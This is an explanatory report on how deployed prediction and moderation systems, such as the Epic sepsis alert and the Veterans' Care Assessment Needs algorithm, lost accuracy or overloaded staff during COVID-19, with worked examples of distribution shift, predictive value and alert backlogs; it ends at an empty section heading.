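# How AI systems behave when the place they are deployed is in crisis

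## What a crisis changes around an AI system

Hospitals, banks, benefit offices and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as identifying patients who are getting worse, payments that look fraudulent and posts that break the rules. These systems rely on a model, a program that has learned from past records to turn inputs into a score or an answer. Developers mostly build and test models on records from ordinary times. A crisis is a period when the conditions a system works in differ sharply from those ordinary times, such as a pandemic, a blackout or a financial shock. Many documented cases of AI systems in crises date from 2020, when COVID-19 changed the conditions around a great many deployed systems within weeks.

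One of them was the Epic Sepsis Model, which US hospitals use to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 patients to three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, while alerts per day rose by 43%. The remaining patients may have been sicker, which would justify the extra alerts, or the new disease may have made the model less accurate. The study did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from its counts. The case raises the general question of what has changed when a system starts to behave differently in a crisis, and how anyone would find out.

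### No attacker and no hidden aim

Most failures of AI systems in a crisis are what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) calls mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing that it will. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. The paper distinguishes mistakes from two problems that much AI safety research concerns: misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses or manipulates a model, and misalignment, in which the model itself pursues an aim its developers did not want. Some failures in a crisis are instead what the paper calls structural risks, harms for which no single party is at fault. For example, a hospital ward can get more correct alarms than its staff can handle, even when everyone is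 doing their job.

Attackers also change a model's inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) mentions images altered, too slightly for the eye to notice, to mislead a classifier. But an attacker looks for changes that fool the model, while a virus or a storm changes the inputs regardless of the model. Keeping attackers out therefore doesn't help the sepsis alarm, and neither does giving the model a better objective. The areas can still overlap, as Shah and colleagues point out, and a fraudster may well take advantage of a pandemic.

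Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper's scope because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They may be right about harm on the scale of humanity, which is their subject. The argument is weaker for a hospital or a benefit office, because testing prevents mistakes to the extent that the tests resemble the conditions of use, and a crisis changes those conditions so that the tests no longer resemble them.

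### Five things that can change

A mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives is called distribution shift, or dataset shift. Statisticians write x for the inputs, y for the outcome the model predicts, and P(y|x) for the probability of the outcome given the inputs. This notation can describe three kinds of shift, and a crisis can also bring two changes that fall outside it.

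Masks are an example of changed inputs. In July 2020 NIST, the US standards agency, published a test of 89 commercial, pre-pandemic face recognition algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person about 0.3% of the time. With a mask on one of the photographs, they failed about 5% of the time, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs, P(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same, because a mask doesn't change who is in the photograph. NIST later found that some developers' newer algorithms made as little as a tenth of their predecessors' errors on masked faces, so the hidden half of the face cannot account for all of the lost accuracy.

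The outcome a model predicts can also become more or less common. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits and Hospital Admissions* reports that visits to 24 US emergency departments fell by 41.5% to 63.5% in early 2020, and that the share of visitors admitted to hospital rose by 22% to 149% once local infections climbed. For a model that predicts admission, this is prevalence shift, a change in P(y). The strict definition also requires P(x|y) to stay constant, meaning that cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Other names for prevalence shift are label shift and prior probability shift.

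A crisis can reduce the number of cases a system handles. US emergency visits fell by 42% in April 2020 compared with a year earlier, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020). *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) found that the fall was uneven at one English hospital, where the people who stayed away were mainly those who walk in, often with wounds. So the patients whom doctors sent home no longer looked like those of the year before, and the strict definition did not hold. This is usual in healthcare, where several of these quantities change together more often than one at a time, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

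Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same inputs imply something different. In 2020, a fever in a hospital patient became weaker evidence of bacterial infection because many patients now had a fever from a virus. Chest X-rays were affected too. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows that a radiologist would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and might now label COVID-19. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) state as fact that the altered link between fever and sepsis caused spurious alerts at the University of Michigan. Wong and colleagues, writing four months later and with one author in common, list it only as a possible cause, which is the safer interpretation.

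The fourth change is in numbers of people rather than probabilities. A surge is a rise in cases, alarms or requests beyond what the available staff or equipment can handle. The same shortage can arise without any extra cases if staff become unavailable. For example, Facebook sent its content reviewers home in March 2020, which left fewer people to judge what users posted (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*).

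Procedures change as well, often because an institution is responding sensibly to the emergency, and these changes can alter patients' records even when the patients are no different. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international coding system until April 2020, so hospitals recorded the first patients under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model that reads diagnosis codes would have received the same code for two diseases, and then a code that was not in its training data. Finlayson and colleagues add that a model's output can also be strongly affected by a new order set (a prepared list of tests and treatments that doctors order together), even when it changes only their timing.

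### The same number of alarms for two reasons

An invented example shows how these changes affect the usual measures of performance. A model scores 1,000 patients for a disease, and the hospital alerts staff to everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. The first column describes an ordinary month. In the second, the disease has spread. In the third, it has not spread, but a virus gives many other patients the same fever.

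| | Ordinary month | Disease spreads | Fever changes meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 280 | 100 |
| of whom flagged | 80 | 224 | 80 |
| of whom missed | 20 | 56 | 20 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 720 | 900 |
| of whom flagged | 90 | 72 | 216 |
| of whom not flagged | 810 | 648 | 684 |
| Alerts in all | 170 | 296 | 296 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 24% |
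| Positive predictive value | 47% | 76% | 27% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, 90 of 900. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease, 80 of 170. PPV depends on the other two and on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease:

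PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Staff receive 296 alerts in each of the changed months, 74% more than before. Three in four alerts are right in one month, and about one in four in the other. A nurse who only hears the alarms can't tell the two months apart, so somebody has to find out what happened to the flagged patients.

The table also narrows the possible explanations for the sepsis case a little. If the hospital sends home 350 patients without the disease in the ordinary month, the system flags 80 sick patients and 55 others. The share of patients with an alert rises from 17% to 21%, but the number of alerts falls from 170 to 135. Sending patients home can therefore raise the rate of alerts but not their number. In the real case the number rose by 43%, so sicker people must also have arrived, or the model must have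 flagged people it would not have flagged before.

When a disease is rare, most alerts are false even if the model is good. With 10 cases among the 1,000 patients instead of 100, the same sensitivity and false positive rate give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones. Something similar happens in practice. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a test of the second version of the Epic model, reports a PPV of 14.5% at a threshold of 25 on the model's 0-to-100 scale, or about six false alerts for each true one. That figure counts each hospital stay once. When every score was counted separately, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts reduces their number, but in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* the PPV stayed low even when repeat alerts were assumed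 to be silenced for eight hours.

Two more measures describe a model's scores rather than its alerts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUROC in the first count above was 0.86. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

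Prevalence shift has a milder version of this effect. When the disease in the table spreads, the odds that a patient has it rise 3.5-fold, from 100:900 to 280:720. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each patient rise by the same factor, so a patient the model scores at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) now has a risk of about 47%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but every probability the model gives is too low. González and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot normally be well calibrated for two populations that differ in prevalence.

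The same arithmetic shows that the terminology is confusing. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) defines the three shifts as changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x). By that definition, the spreading disease also counts as concept shift, because P(y|x) rose from 20% to 47%, even though the disease still produces the same signs. It is more useful to ask what changed first. One correction to the odds fixes all the scores if only the prevalence changed. But if fever has become a better or worse way to tell who has the disease, the error differs from patient to patient and no single correction can fix it.

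### The model is one part of the system

Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing extensive surgery on everyone above a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At Michigan the sepsis alarm sounded at a score of 6. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. If that percentage is accurate, patients who score exactly 6 produce nearly 16 false alerts for each true one. That ratio may be acceptable in a quiet month but not when nurses have no time to spare, even if the model is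 as accurate as before.

When a system raises an alert or is unsure about a case, the case joins a queue for staff to check. These staff are the human fallback. Suppose the staff in the invented hospital can check 200 alerts a month and take them in no particular order. In the ordinary month they check all 170. In either of the other months they check 200 of 296, and the share of sick patients they attend to drops from 80% to 54%. The model's sensitivity is 80% throughout, so a report on the model alone would show nothing wrong.

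When YouTube chose its threshold in the spring of 2020, it had far fewer reviewers than usual. It could either flag only what people could still check, or remove more videos automatically and accept more errors. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it chose the second, and removals more than doubled in a quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, and the number of appeals also doubled, so about four times as many videos were reinstated. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so this does not mean that half of all removals were wrong. To reduce the effect of errors on users, YouTube also mostly stopped giving strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed.

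Facebook's moderation software improved in the second quarter of 2020, while human review and appeals became less available. Rosen reports that the company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech that quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, and that its own systems found 95% of them, up from 89%. It acted on less material about suicide and self-injury, where it relies heavily on people, and could not always offer users an appeal. With fewer appeals, Facebook had fewer chances to discover wrong decisions, so the higher totals are poor evidence of accuracy.

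How much a model's accuracy matters depends on what happens after its output. A phone that fails to recognise its masked owner still opens with a passcode, so the failure delays the owner by only a few seconds. In the sepsis case, Wong and colleagues observe that even accurate alerts might have done limited good, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and the patients now had COVID-19.

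## Why predictions get worse, and by how much

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses in a crisis only if they know what happened to the people it scored. Hospitals record this for nearly every patient, so most of the measurements from 2020 come from medicine. Researchers usually take a model trained on patients from before the pandemic, run it on patients from 2020 and compare its scores with the outcomes. Often no doctor saw the scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores would have changed anyone's care.

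### Fewer easy patients

Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on records from Southampton General, the English hospital where walk-in patients stayed away. The model predicts whether the hospital will admit an emergency department patient at the time a nurse first assesses them. Its inputs included age, complaint, vital signs, means of arrival and conditions noted at earlier visits. The researchers divided 82,402 attendances by date, using 40,309 to train the model, 37,367 from before the lockdown of 23 March 2020 to test it, and 4,726 from the weeks after to test it again.

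The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, so the model ranked about 83% of pairs of patients correctly instead of 86%. When the researchers compared the two periods at a fixed sensitivity of 75%, the loss appeared as false alarms, with the model flagging more of the patients who then went home.

Another common measure, average precision, improved. It is roughly the precision, or PPV, averaged over every level of sensitivity, and is also called the area under the precision-recall curve. A model that scored patients at random would have an average precision equal to the prevalence, so the measure tends to rise when the outcome becomes more common. Duckworth and colleagues attribute the improvement to the much larger share of visitors that Southampton was admitting. Anyone who monitored only average precision would have concluded that the pandemic had made the model better.

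The ranking may have got worse because the easy patients had gone. It isn't hard to predict that someone who walks in with a cut hand will go home. When such people stay away, the remaining patients are more alike, and the model makes more mistakes on average even if it is as good as ever with each kind of patient. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate this effect from a change in what the inputs imply:

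change in average error = [E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀)

Here Z₀ is the model's average error on patients with given inputs in the ordinary period, and Z₁ is the same average in the crisis. E₀ is an average over the patients who come in during the ordinary period, and E₁ is an average over those who come in during the crisis. The part in square brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the rest is the effect of concept shift.

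Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients with wounds and 30% of patients with breathing trouble, and each group makes up half of all patients. The average error is 20%. If patients with wounds shrink to a fifth of the total, the average error rises to 26%, although the model is no less accurate for either group. If the error on breathing trouble also rises to 35%, the average reaches 30%. Covariate shift accounts for 6 of the 10 added points and concept shift for 4. The 4 points may remain even after the patients with wounds come back, which will remove the other 6.

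Duckworth and colleagues say they could not divide their own loss in this way, but they found that the records had changed along with the patients. The hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" more often and recorded signs of a virus, such as low blood oxygen, in a more detailed field. The researchers used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, to track how much each input contributed. The complaint came to matter less, and the detailed field and the breathing rate more. SHAP measures how much a model relied on each input, but not whether that reliance was justified.

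### A fixed list and fewer sick people

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to find primary care patients who are likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They calculated a score for each veteran every December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with the outcome by the following March. Veterans with the top 10% of scores counted as high-risk.

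No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But by 2020 the positive predictive value (PPV) had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimate that the algorithm flagged 18,288 more veterans who neither entered hospital nor died. Over the same years the prevalence of the outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, which by itself lowers PPV.

Kolla and colleagues published the counts needed to work out how much of the fall is arithmetic. The two middle columns are this report's own calculations, and all columns show numbers per 10,000 veterans.

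| | 2016, observed | Only prevalence changes | Prevalence changes, list stays the same length | 2020, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hospital or die | 376 | 297 | 297 | 297 |
| of whom flagged | 182 | 144 | 144 | 142 |
| Flagged by mistake | 817 | 824 | 855 | 857 |
| Flagged in all | 999 | 968 | 999 | 999 |
| Sensitivity | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
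| PPV | 18.2% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.2% |

(The rounded counts give PPVs a tenth of a point below the published ones.) The second column keeps the sensitivity and false positive rate of 2016 and changes only the prevalence:

PPV = (0.484 × 0.0297) / (0.484 × 0.0297 + 0.0849 × 0.9703) ≈ 0.149

This column has only 968 people flagged, which cannot happen under the Veterans' rule. The rule ranks veterans by score and flags the top tenth, however healthy they are that year. When fewer of them are likely to enter hospital, the list stays the same length and includes healthier people. If none of the 31 extra people enters hospital or dies, as the third column assumes, the PPV is 14.4%. If they do so at the same rate as everyone else on the list, it is 14.9%. The fall in prevalence therefore accounts for between 3.3 and 3.8 of the 4 points, which leaves only a few tenths of a point to be explained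 by the algorithm getting worse at its task.

The false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8% for the same reason. With sensitivity unchanged and the list at its usual length, the rate had to rise by this much. This increase alone accounts for about 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives.

Kolla and colleagues tried to reduce the drift by retraining the algorithm on the 2016 records without 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and some blood tests. The drift was no smaller. The arithmetic also explains this failure, since removing inputs does not make hospital stays more common.

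It is also unclear how much of the fall the pandemic caused. The counts give PPVs of 18.2%, 18.7%, 18.4%, 15.7% and 14.2% for 2016 to 2020. The largest drop is between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, whose outcomes were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States. Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018 as the period before the pandemic and 2019 with 2020 as its start, so this drop appears only in the total change from 2016 to 2020. Hospitals may have emptied fast enough in March to cause it, or there may have been some other change in how often veterans entered hospital or how staff recorded admissions.

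A lower prevalence does not mean that veterans were healthier, either. Someone who would have gone into hospital in 2018 but stayed at home in early 2021 to avoid infection counts as a false positive, even if they were just as ill. The outcome, like the admissions in Southampton, reflects both illness and who gets a bed.

Calibration got worse. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The AUROC remained stable, but Kolla and colleagues found that the probabilities were wrong for the veterans with the highest scores, where they matter most. Correcting the probabilities without changing the order of the veterans would not change who is on the list. The errors also affected a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6%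 and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but the proportion of false positives among those who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%.

When an alert threshold is a fixed score rather than a rank, the number of alerts can fall as the number of sick people falls. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* (Castro, McCoy and Perlis, 2021) took a model built on first-wave COVID-19 patients at six Massachusetts hospitals and applied it to 2,892 patients admitted between June 2020 and January 2021. The threshold was the score that had marked the riskiest 20% of the training patients. The death rate had fallen from 11.1% to 5.8%, and the share of flagged patients who died (the PPV) fell from 46% to 22%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Sensitivity and the false positive rate changed little at the academic hospitals, and sensitivity rose at the community hospitals,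 so the PPV fell mainly because fewer patients died. By a rough count from the published tables, the share of patients flagged also fell, from about 22% to 18%.

### Rare deaths and the top of the list

Prevalence cannot explain why predictions got worse at a university hospital in Munich. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predicted which surgical patients would die, using only information available before the operation. The main model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on operations between June 2014 and March 2020 and tested it on the 2,251 patients of April and May 2020. Before the pandemic, 0.8% of patients died, compared with 1.0% in those two months. A slightly higher prevalence should, if anything, have raised average precision.

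Average precision fell by about half, from 0.144 to 0.074, while AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.914. A neural network trained on the same data ended at the same two values.

The two measures can disagree this much because deaths are rare. The AUROC compares every patient who died with every patient who survived, and most survivors were healthy people whom the model ranks low. Average precision depends mainly on the survivors whom the model ranks near the top. At the threshold the researchers chose, the false positive rate rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. That is an increase of only 3.3 percentage points, but it means 45% more false alarms for the same number of survivors.

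The likely cause is that the hospital had postponed planned operations. Emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of cases, and the share of patients whom anaesthetists graded as having severe disease, among those with a grade, went from about 21% to 28%. More of the survivors now looked like people who die. The model recovered without any change to it, with an AUROC of 0.944 in the second wave, from October 2020 to May 2021. There was plenty of COVID-19 in Germany that winter, but the hospital's mix of patients had moved back towards normal. (A version retrained on first-wave data did worse once that wave was over.)

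This evidence is limited because only 22 of the 2,251 patients died. The published 95% interval for the lower average precision of 0.074 is 0.064 to 0.086, about as narrow as it would be if all 2,251 patients counted equally. But average precision depends heavily on where the 22 deaths fall in the ranking, so the true uncertainty must be a good deal larger. The model's average precision in later periods varied between 0.118 and 0.177, so 0.074 does stand out, but moving a few patients up or down the ranking could change that figure considerably.

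Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, repeated the exercise at the same hospital with 269 models of several types. Between January to March 2020 and April to May, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and mean average precision fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which rules out a quirk of one algorithm. However, all 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so using more models did not add patients, and the very small p-values in the paper come from comparing models rather than patients. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Mean average precision was only 0.12 on the validation data from 2014 to 2019, so January to March 2020 was an unusually good period to compare with.

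### Test scores that were too good

Some apparent drops in accuracy are corrections of an earlier estimate that was too high. During the pandemic, hospitals wanted a quick way to find infected patients, and many researchers trained models to diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained such models at a hospital in Linz, Austria, and evaluated them in three ways. They had 9,014 cases from 2020 with a COVID-19 test and added 70,870 cases from 2019, which they could safely label negative.

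| Test of the XGBoost model | Share positive | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all patients, 2019 and 2020 | 1.2% | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| Random fifth of the 2020 patients only | 8.2% | 0.917 | 0.622 |
| Patients of November and December 2020, after training on earlier ones | 31.6% | 0.814 | 0.708 |

The first test is the easiest because most of its negatives are ordinary patients from 2019, who had no particular reason to resemble people with COVID-19. In 2020 the hospital mainly tested people it suspected of having the disease, so many of the negatives in the second test had a similar illness, and the model could no longer rely on differences between 2019 and 2020 patients. Only the third test matches how a hospital would use the model, because a deployed model is trained on past patients and then scores new ones. By November, the virus, the season and the reasons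 for testing had all changed.

The model put 4% of pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 19% in the third. A hospital that bought it because of the first result would have got about five times as many ranking errors as it expected. Average precision rose throughout because positives were becoming more common, so by that measure the model appears to do best on the hardest test.

Roland and colleagues also simulated how a careful hospital might use a model. Each month they trained it on past patients, checked it on the latest month and then applied it to the next. The AUROC was lower than expected in most months, but the only significant difference came in December 2020, when it was higher than expected. Even a check on last month's patients can therefore overestimate or underestimate performance. For predicting which COVID-19 patients would die, changing the test lowered the AUROC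 less. The best model scored 0.881 with random splits and 0.857 when the data were split by date.

The same suspicion applies to the Munich comparison, since the AUROC of 0.951 came from a random split and the 0.914 from a later period. The follow-up by Kagerbauer and colleagues gives fairly good evidence against it. Their models did at least as well on patients from January to March 2020, who came after the training data, as on a random part of the earlier data, and performance dropped only in April.

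### When patients miss their tests

A model can also fail to flag people at risk because it has less data about them. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines Conversation Connect, an algorithm that a large US cancer centre had used since January 2019. Before each appointment, the algorithm uses 159 variables covering the previous six months to estimate the patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10% or more, it prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care.

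Between June and December 2020, the system missed 57.5% of the deaths it was meant to predict, up from 41.0% before the pandemic. The share of appointments it marked as high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, although overall mortality was similar. Video and telephone appointments rose from almost none to 26% of the total, and the share of appointments with no preceding blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without a preceding blood test and 14.0% for those with one.

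The missing tests may well have contributed to the loss, as Parikh and colleagues conclude, but they can't fully explain it. If the model never flagged anyone without a blood test and kept flagging the same share of everyone else, the rise in untested patients would lower the high-risk share from 34.7% to 32.0%, which is less than half of the fall. Patients who were still tested may have had fewer tests. Some untested patients may also have been healthier, in which case a lower score was correct for them.

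The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports that neither the model's overall ability to rank patients nor its calibration markedly declined. If many patients score close to the alert threshold, a small change in scores can cause a large change in the number of alerts. A patient whose estimated risk falls from 11% to 9% hardly moves in the ranking, but the doctor no longer gets an alert.

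### Do crises break models?

Nearly all the models in these studies could still rank people by risk. The AUROC fell by 0.03 in Southampton, by about 0.04 in Munich and by 0.02 for deaths in Massachusetts. The Linz figures fell further, but much of that drop came from comparing results on an easy test with results on a hard one.

Some models did not become measurably less useful. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals on patients up to 2021. No AUROC differed significantly between years. For kidney injury at one hospital, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The models also did not produce a surge of alerts, as the Epic sepsis model did in US hospitals. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough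 to change the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions.

This is useful counter-evidence, but it has two limitations. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models. The hospitals' diagnosis codes also did not record when a condition began. An alert therefore counted as correct even if it came after the patient fell ill, and a model that only recognised sepsis already being treated would look stable in any year.

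Results from medical imaging are similar. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that AUROC hardly changed during the first COVID-19 wave, although a statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected a change in the data. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that a model for predicting blood culture results kept an AUROC of 0.78 from October 2021 to September 2022, within the range of its original tests, even though its training data contained no COVID-19 patients. The hospital had already had a year and a half to adapt when that period began, so that result is evidence about a long disruption, not a sudden one.

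A fall of 0.03 or 0.04 in the AUROC is small, but it can mean a large relative rise in errors when a good model made few to begin with. In Munich, the main model's AUROC fell by 4%, while the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, an increase of three quarters. In Southampton, the share rose by about a fifth.

More importantly, staff act on alerts and probabilities rather than on an AUROC, and those changed more than the ranking of patients did. At the health insurer and provider Kaiser Permanente Washington, 43 in 1,000 recorded COVID-19 infections led to hospitalization or death within two weeks in 2020, compared with 9 in 1,000 in 2022. In *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model*, Coley, Hays and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model on past infections and tested it on those of the next two months. The AUROC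 was moderately stable, but at a fixed threshold, sensitivity ranged from under 30% to over 50%, and the PPV fell from 15–22% to under 7%. If doctors had been advised to offer treatment above a certain score, the share of severe cases they caught and the share of alerts that were false would have varied from season to season.

Averages can also hide a group for whom the model failed. Singh and colleagues argue that performance rarely declines evenly, and the Massachusetts data support this. For predicting severe illness, the overall AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.78. Among patients aged 50 to 69 it fell from 0.83 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.89) to 0.69 (0.62 to 0.76), and the intervals do not overlap. Among those aged 70 and over it barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.77. Castro and colleagues looked at about a dozen groups, so one could stand out by chance, but the AUROC for predicting deaths also fell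 by 0.13 among patients aged 50 to 69.

This is hard to see in the overall figure because it includes many easy comparisons between people of different ages. Ranking an 85-year-old above a 30-year-old raises a model's score, though any doctor could do it. In the later Massachusetts data, the AUROC within every age group was lower than the AUROC for all patients together, for both severe illness and death. A doctor deciding between two patients of 60 needs the figure for that age group, which had fallen most.

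There is less evidence about particular weeks. Duckworth and colleagues plotted the AUROC week by week and found no significant loss in the first weeks of March 2020, when patients' behaviour was already changing, and only a small one later. With fewer than a thousand patients a week, they could have detected a large drop but not a moderate one, and their data stop at the end of April. The Munich researchers combined two months to get 22 deaths, and Castro and colleagues combined a quiet summer with the second wave. The Veterans study is by far the largest, with 27.8 million observations, but it is the least informative about particular weeks because it uses only scores from December and so includes no predictions made between January and November 2020.

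## More alarms and requests than people can answer

An accurate alert does nothing for a patient if no nurse has time to act on it. Similarly, a machine that stops and asks for help gets none while the person it asks is busy with other machines. Measures of accuracy such as the AUROC do not capture this failure, because it depends on how many alerts or requests arrive, how long each takes to handle and how many people are available to answer. A crisis can change all three without changing the model's accuracy.

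### Sepsis alerts in emptier hospitals

Counts of Epic sepsis alerts from 2020 show how quickly the load on staff can grow. Wong and colleagues aligned 24 hospitals by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 patient, counting at most one alert per patient per day. The figures below combine all 24 hospitals.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
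| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The 43% rise in alerts and the 35% fall in patients mentioned earlier are the changes from the first row to the three-week mark. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

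In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by only 13%. In the third week, the number of patients hardly changed and alerts rose by 31%. The fall in patients can therefore explain only part of the rise in alerts relative to patients. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equaled only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual figure was 21%, which leaves 410 alerts a day that the fall in patients can't explain.

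The study did not measure accuracy, so the cause could be sicker patients, false alarms from the model, or both. Sicker patients are a plausible cause because more than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and a model designed to detect patients in danger should flag many of them.

Whether the pause was a good decision depends largely on which explanation is right. If the model was giving false alarms, Michigan lost little by silencing it. If the patients were sicker, Michigan silenced true warnings in the weeks when they were most frequent, although staff may have been watching those patients closely anyway.

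This matters much less for the nurses' workload, because an alert takes time to check whether it is right or wrong. Spread evenly, 410 extra alerts would mean 17 more per hospital per day. If a nurse needed 15 minutes to check each one (an invented figure), that would take more than four hours of nursing a day in every hospital. The actual burden was uneven, as the share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones.

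### How a backlog grows

Suppose 20 assistants help machines over a network, each handling one request a minute, for a total of 20. Usually 10 requests arrive each minute, but then something happens and 30 arrive each minute for half an hour.

backlog = (arrivals − clearances) × duration = (30 − 20) × 30 = 300 requests

wait for the last in line = backlog / clearances = 300 / 20 = 15 minutes

time to catch up = backlog / (clearances − later arrivals) = 300 / (20 − 10) = 30 minutes

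Half an hour of extra requests has caused an hour of delays. Over that hour 1,200 requests arrive, exactly the number the assistants can clear. A manager who looked only at the hourly total would conclude there were enough assistants, even though the average request waited seven and a half minutes.

If a team can handle 20 requests a minute, it keeps up with steady arrivals at that rate, but at 21 a minute the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. A team can therefore cope for hours as the situation worsens and then fall behind quickly. How fast it recovers depends on how far arrivals then drop below its capacity. If they fell only to 18 a minute, clearing a backlog of 300 requests would take two and a half hours.

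How much harm a delay does depends on what happens in the meantime. If an alert about a patient goes unread, the patient is roughly as well off as they would have been without the model, provided that staff still check patients in the usual way. But a self-driving car that stops in the middle of an intersection to wait for an answer blocks traffic.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

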